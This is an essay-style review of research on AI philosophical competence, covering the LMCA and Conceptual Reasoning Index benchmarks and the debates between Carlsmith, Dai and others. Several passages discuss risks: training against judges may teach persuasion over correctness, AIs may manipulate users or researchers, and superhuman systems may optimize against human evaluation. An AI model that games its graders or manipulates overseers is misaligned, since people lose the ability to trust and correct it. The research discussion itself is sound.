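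Each item in the dataset pairs a short position with a critique of it. Experts read the critique and give it marks from 0 to 1 for its strength, its correctness, how central its target is to the position, and several other qualities, along with an overall mark. In one item, the position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
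2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05, since the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia thinks, and anyone can report a moral belief without sharing it. According to another critique, the second premise is implicitly a moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same experts gave this second critique 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a language model made by Anthropic, gave the first critique 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much.

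In these first tests, models that were stronger overall were also better judges of arguments. But letting a model reason at length before answering didn't usually help, even though reasoning models had recently made rapid progress in mathematics and coding. This result fits the view that training on problems with checkable answers doesn't automatically improve judgement elsewhere, but it is a year old and covers only a few models.

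The dataset, called LMCA, has since grown from 951 rated critiques to 1,461. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined it with two other tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | Size | Share of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rate critiques as experts would | 1,461 critiques | 60% |
| ACCoRD | Give probabilities and preferences that are logically consistent | 567 hand-checked constraints | 20% |
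| DTBench | Answer multiple-choice questions about decision theory | 407 questions | 20% |

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's overall marks and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Experts disagree somewhat among themselves, so even an ideal judge would score only about 85. With full marks on the other two tests, the highest realistic score on the index is 0.6 × 85 + 20 + 20, or 91. Of the models tested by 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 73.6, give or take 2.1. Its maker, Anthropic, collaborated on the index. Scores have risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that the best models will start to approach the LMCA ceiling in about a year.

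These results bear on whether the philosophical and strategic competence of leading AIs will inevitably lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science, a question Forethought asked Dai in its 2026 interview. Cooper and colleagues agree that models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or proof. But a steady rise is some evidence that models can learn philosophical judgement. Whether the lag is dangerous depends on how large it still is when people start relying on AIs for decisions they can't reverse, which the index doesn't measure.

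### What the scores leave out

A model could gain marks on LMCA by recognising the style of a critique instead of judging its quality. When Cooper and colleagues described the first version, they warned that the long critiques they had written themselves were almost always strong, while those written by models were disproportionately weak. This weakness is poor evidence about how well models can argue, however, because the team deliberately collected many model-written critiques on which its best automatic judges disagreed.

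One person, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the critiques, and other researchers independently rated some of them. For about 50 critiques, four to six people gave marks separately and then discussed them for seven to eight hours. The raters agreed with each other more than people agreed with models. Raters can agree on a critique's overall mark even when they judge its strength and centrality differently. One rater thought that an objection to a voting system was fairly strong and aimed at a central point (0.67 and 0.50), while another thought it very strong but less central (0.94 and 0.34). Both gave it 0.35 overall. But four of the six raters of the first version now work together at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and their agreement doesn't show that philosophers from other traditions would give the same marks.

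DTBench shows the difference between reasoning about a philosophical theory and choosing one. Its 407 questions have correct answers and concern situations in which an agent meets a copy of itself or someone who can predict its actions. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, got 98% of them right. Another 130 questions cover the model's attitudes, such as which approach to decision theory it favours, but the index excludes them. A model can therefore come close to full marks without being assessed on whether it favours the right theory.

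Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, tested another skill by asking twelve leading models to take a moral principle, identify what matters in a situation, and set out the steps from premises to a verdict. They then varied the output format and the wording of the questions, and checked whether the source passage made any difference. These checks matter because a model that can reproduce the form of a tidy moral argument may score well with little reasoning.

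There is less evidence about how well models propose philosophical arguments. Cooper and colleagues can test this by having one model write a new critique of a position and another rate it after seeing expert marks for existing critiques of the same position. They report that these ratings are fairly accurate but don't yet count them in the index. The *AI Philosophy Competition* is a more direct test. Entrants submit essays written mainly by AI, with a report on how they produced each one, and a committee that includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will judge them. Entries close on 31 October 2026, and results are due at the end of January. The rules allow some human guidance, so the quality of an essay may partly reflect the entrant's skill.

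None of these tests measures updating, which would require following a system through a long inquiry to see how its standards change.

### Philosophy has no proof checker

Mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean and have a computer check every step, a safeguard that philosophers lack. A developer can also use a proof checker during training to reward a model for each valid proof, whether or not anyone finds it convincing.

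Computers can check the reasoning in a small part of philosophy. Some philosophers write impossibility proofs, which show that several reasonable-seeming principles can't all be true. A computer can check the derivation, but it can't settle which principle to give up, which is usually what people wanted to know. Finding principles worth combining is also hard. In one informal trial, a writer asked Claude for new impossibility proofs in three separate sessions. The writer found one somewhat interesting, though its conclusion was intuitively obvious, and the other two uninteresting. A reader then noticed that the first proof introduced an axiom it never used. Three attempts are too few to show what models can do, but they illustrate how a proof can be valid and still contribute nothing to philosophy.

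For the rest of philosophy, developers have to rely on somebody's judgement, and a system that learns to satisfy a judge may just learn to persuade. Suppose a model's essays contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and its judges catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 20% of the subtle ones. If training removes every error the judges catch, 5 obvious and 40 subtle errors remain. The essays now have 45 errors instead of 100, but most of those left are subtle, and readers may reasonably have become more trusting. This is why some people who want AIs to help with philosophy hesitate to recommend training them for it. A more skilful AI philosopher could also make a stronger case for a false conclusion, and its users would have more trouble noticing.

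### Carlsmith's case for human-like philosophy

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith accepts that philosophy is especially hard to evaluate but thinks researchers can already make progress. He works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself.

Carlsmith sees philosophy as a way of extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, such as when people ask whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Dai made a similar connection in 2019 and added that people can sometimes notice when a case is unlike anything they know, and feel confused instead of answering confidently. AIs will meet many such cases, some of them too complicated to explain to anyone. Carlsmith suspects that there is often no objectively correct way to extend a concept, but that people still care how it is done. He therefore asks for *human-like* philosophy, meaning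 the kind people would endorse on reflection, rather than correct philosophy.

He thinks the AI must be both capable of this kind of philosophy and disposed to use it. He expects capability to come eventually with general intelligence, because an AI that surpasses people at everything will also know how they would extend their own concepts. He worries more about disposition, because an AI could know how people would reason and still reason differently.

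Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. An AI may foresee that a user will say yes if it describes a choice one way and no if it describes it another way. It can't find out which description is fair by asking the user, because it would have to phrase that question too. Current ideas about where persuasion becomes manipulation are too imprecise to settle many such cases. Carlsmith thinks it could be catastrophic if AIs systematically manipulated people.

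However, he generally rejects the view that people must solve philosophy, or even know how they would solve it, before they build powerful AI. Nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that killing everyone or lying about one's motives is bad. Developers could first build AIs that avoid such behaviour and follow instructions, then use their help with the harder questions. Many philosophical mistakes are also tolerable, and societies make them all the time. Manipulation is an exception to his plan, because the AIs helping with the research could already be manipulating the researchers.

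He suggests training models on excellent examples of people applying a principle to a new case, and having people evaluate reasoning that they could not have produced. Researchers could also examine what happens inside a model as it reasons. He would let AIs reflect on their values at length, and perhaps modify themselves in a secure setting, to see where they end up, which would test Dai's third part.

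### Dai's reply

Dai welcomed the essay but thought it understated the difficulties. He listed five:

- Human feedback is slow and expensive, and there is no trustworthy final standard behind it. If AIs surpass people at most things while their philosophy is still weak or distorted, it may be too late to stop.
- Human evaluations don't seem safe when a superhuman system is optimizing against them.
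- Techniques for supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors have been underwhelming so far, and philosophy seems to pose special problems for them.
- An AI may seem philosophically competent without having learned all the important parts of human philosophy in time.
- People disagree so much that a great deal of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would have to impose one tradition on everyone or have AIs reproduce the whole range, and Dai found neither acceptable.

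Carlsmith had anticipated the last point. He compares "whose philosophy?" to the familiar question of whose wishes an AI should follow, and leaves both questions open. That is reasonable in an essay about technique, but a company that has to choose its training data still faces the problem.

Carlsmith and Dai disagree most about timing. Carlsmith's plan works if early philosophical mistakes are mostly correctable, so that AIs that are mediocre at philosophy can help people build better ones. Dai's first point is that a civilization may have no chance to go back and correct its mistakes. He later noticed that this could be avoided if the AIs themselves realise that they are poor at philosophy and that this is a reason to pause. He expected them to lack this strategic sense by default, though he thought that lack might be somewhat easier to fix than philosophical incompetence.

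An alignment writer argued in 2025 that it is risky to leave some philosophical questions entirely to AIs. These are questions, such as which decision theory to use or which prior beliefs are reasonable, that no observation can settle but whose answers help define what a catastrophic mistake is. Suppose an AI commits to doing whatever the wisest version of its present self would want, and defines wisdom partly in terms of its present Bayesian priors. If it later concludes that Bayesian reasoning is mistaken, the commitment still binds it to a standard it no longer accepts. The example repeats Dai's 2010 worry with an AI that can see the flaw but can't act on it. The first AIs that people rely on would therefore need suitable attitudes to these questions from the start, and good behaviour on tasks that people can check doesn't guarantee that they have those attitudes.

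### Training better philosophers than ourselves

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful than Dai. *Can AI do philosophy?*, written during a visit to Forethought, gives about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog rates the models of the time as better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students, and thinks future AIs will probably get closer to the truth than people do, even if they don't reach it.

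The main argument is an analogy with evolution. Evolution did not select people for being right about Newcomb's problem, yet they acquired enough general intelligence to reason about it. Developers who deliberately aim at philosophical skill should be able to do at least as well. The argument generalizes from human success, so it assumes that people have philosophical knowledge, which some of Dai's readers doubted.

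One of the blogger's proposals is for philosophers to grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not on their conclusions, until the AIs reason somewhat better than the graders. Those AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. The proposal relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. In an interview on the same subject, Fin Moorhouse of Forethought doubted that repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to. If each generation passed on 95% of what matters in its standards, only about 60% would be left after ten generations, unless later ones recovered what earlier ones had lost. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several lines of AIs and trusting them where they agree. But lines that learned from the same books may share mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks.

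The blogger thinks another plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is arguably the most promising. Developers would train many AIs with different *epistemic constitutions*, broad policies on matters such as how much weight to give intuitions and how to trade simplicity against fit. They would test which constitution does best on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put philosophical questions to the winner. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* attributes to Williamson the view that philosophy is an ordinary science. If he is right, there is good reason to expect the winning methods to transfer to philosophy.

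Checkable questions may not test the policies that matter. Suppose two constitutions are identical except that one gives great weight to intuitions about fairness and the other gives them none. Systems following them will make the same weather forecasts and prove the same theorems, so the constitutions will tie, even though the systems will disagree about how to divide a scarce medicine. Solomonoff induction has the same limitation when two hypotheses predict the same data. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that morality may depend on having the right intuitions to begin with.

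### A standard for judging a learned philosopher

A formal theory of philosophy could help even if nobody ever programs an AI with it. In prediction, theory supplies a target that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Grau-Moya and colleagues could measure how far their networks fell short of the best forecasts for simple sources because mathematicians had already worked out those forecasts. Cooper and colleagues can measure only how far a model departs from human marks. A model that finds a real flaw every expert overlooked loses points for it, so the score can't distinguish a model that has surpassed the experts from one that still falls short of them.

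Cooper and colleagues describe a partial remedy. The main rater reviewed her largest disagreements with the strongest models, and raters can revise a mark when someone shows them something they missed. This works as long as people can follow the explanation and tell a correction from a clever excuse.

ACCoRD shows how a formal theory can expose an error without anyone knowing the answer. Suppose a model gives a probability of 40% that fish feel pain and 50% that both fish and shrimps do. At least one figure is wrong, because two things can't be more likely together than one of them is alone. A richer theory might justify further tests. For example, researchers could show two copies of a model the same ten arguments about animal minds in different orders. If the copies reached opposite conclusions, researchers would want to know whether good philosophical reasoning permits this. Probability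 theory rules this out for ideal Bayesian agents, whose final beliefs don't depend on the order of the evidence. Nobody has an equally clear answer for a reasoner that is still working out what the arguments imply, or whose standards change as it reads.

A theory could also address Dai's objection that nobody would think to test for an undiscovered kind of failure. Putnam found the weakness of computable predictors by proof rather than by testing them, and with a comparable result about philosophical reasoners, examiners would know what to test for.

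Even if nobody could run the theory in full, it might give definite answers to a few simple problems, as Bayes' rule does in the example with two coins. Examiners could then check a machine that had learned philosophy against those answers, instead of relying on whether they found it persuasive.
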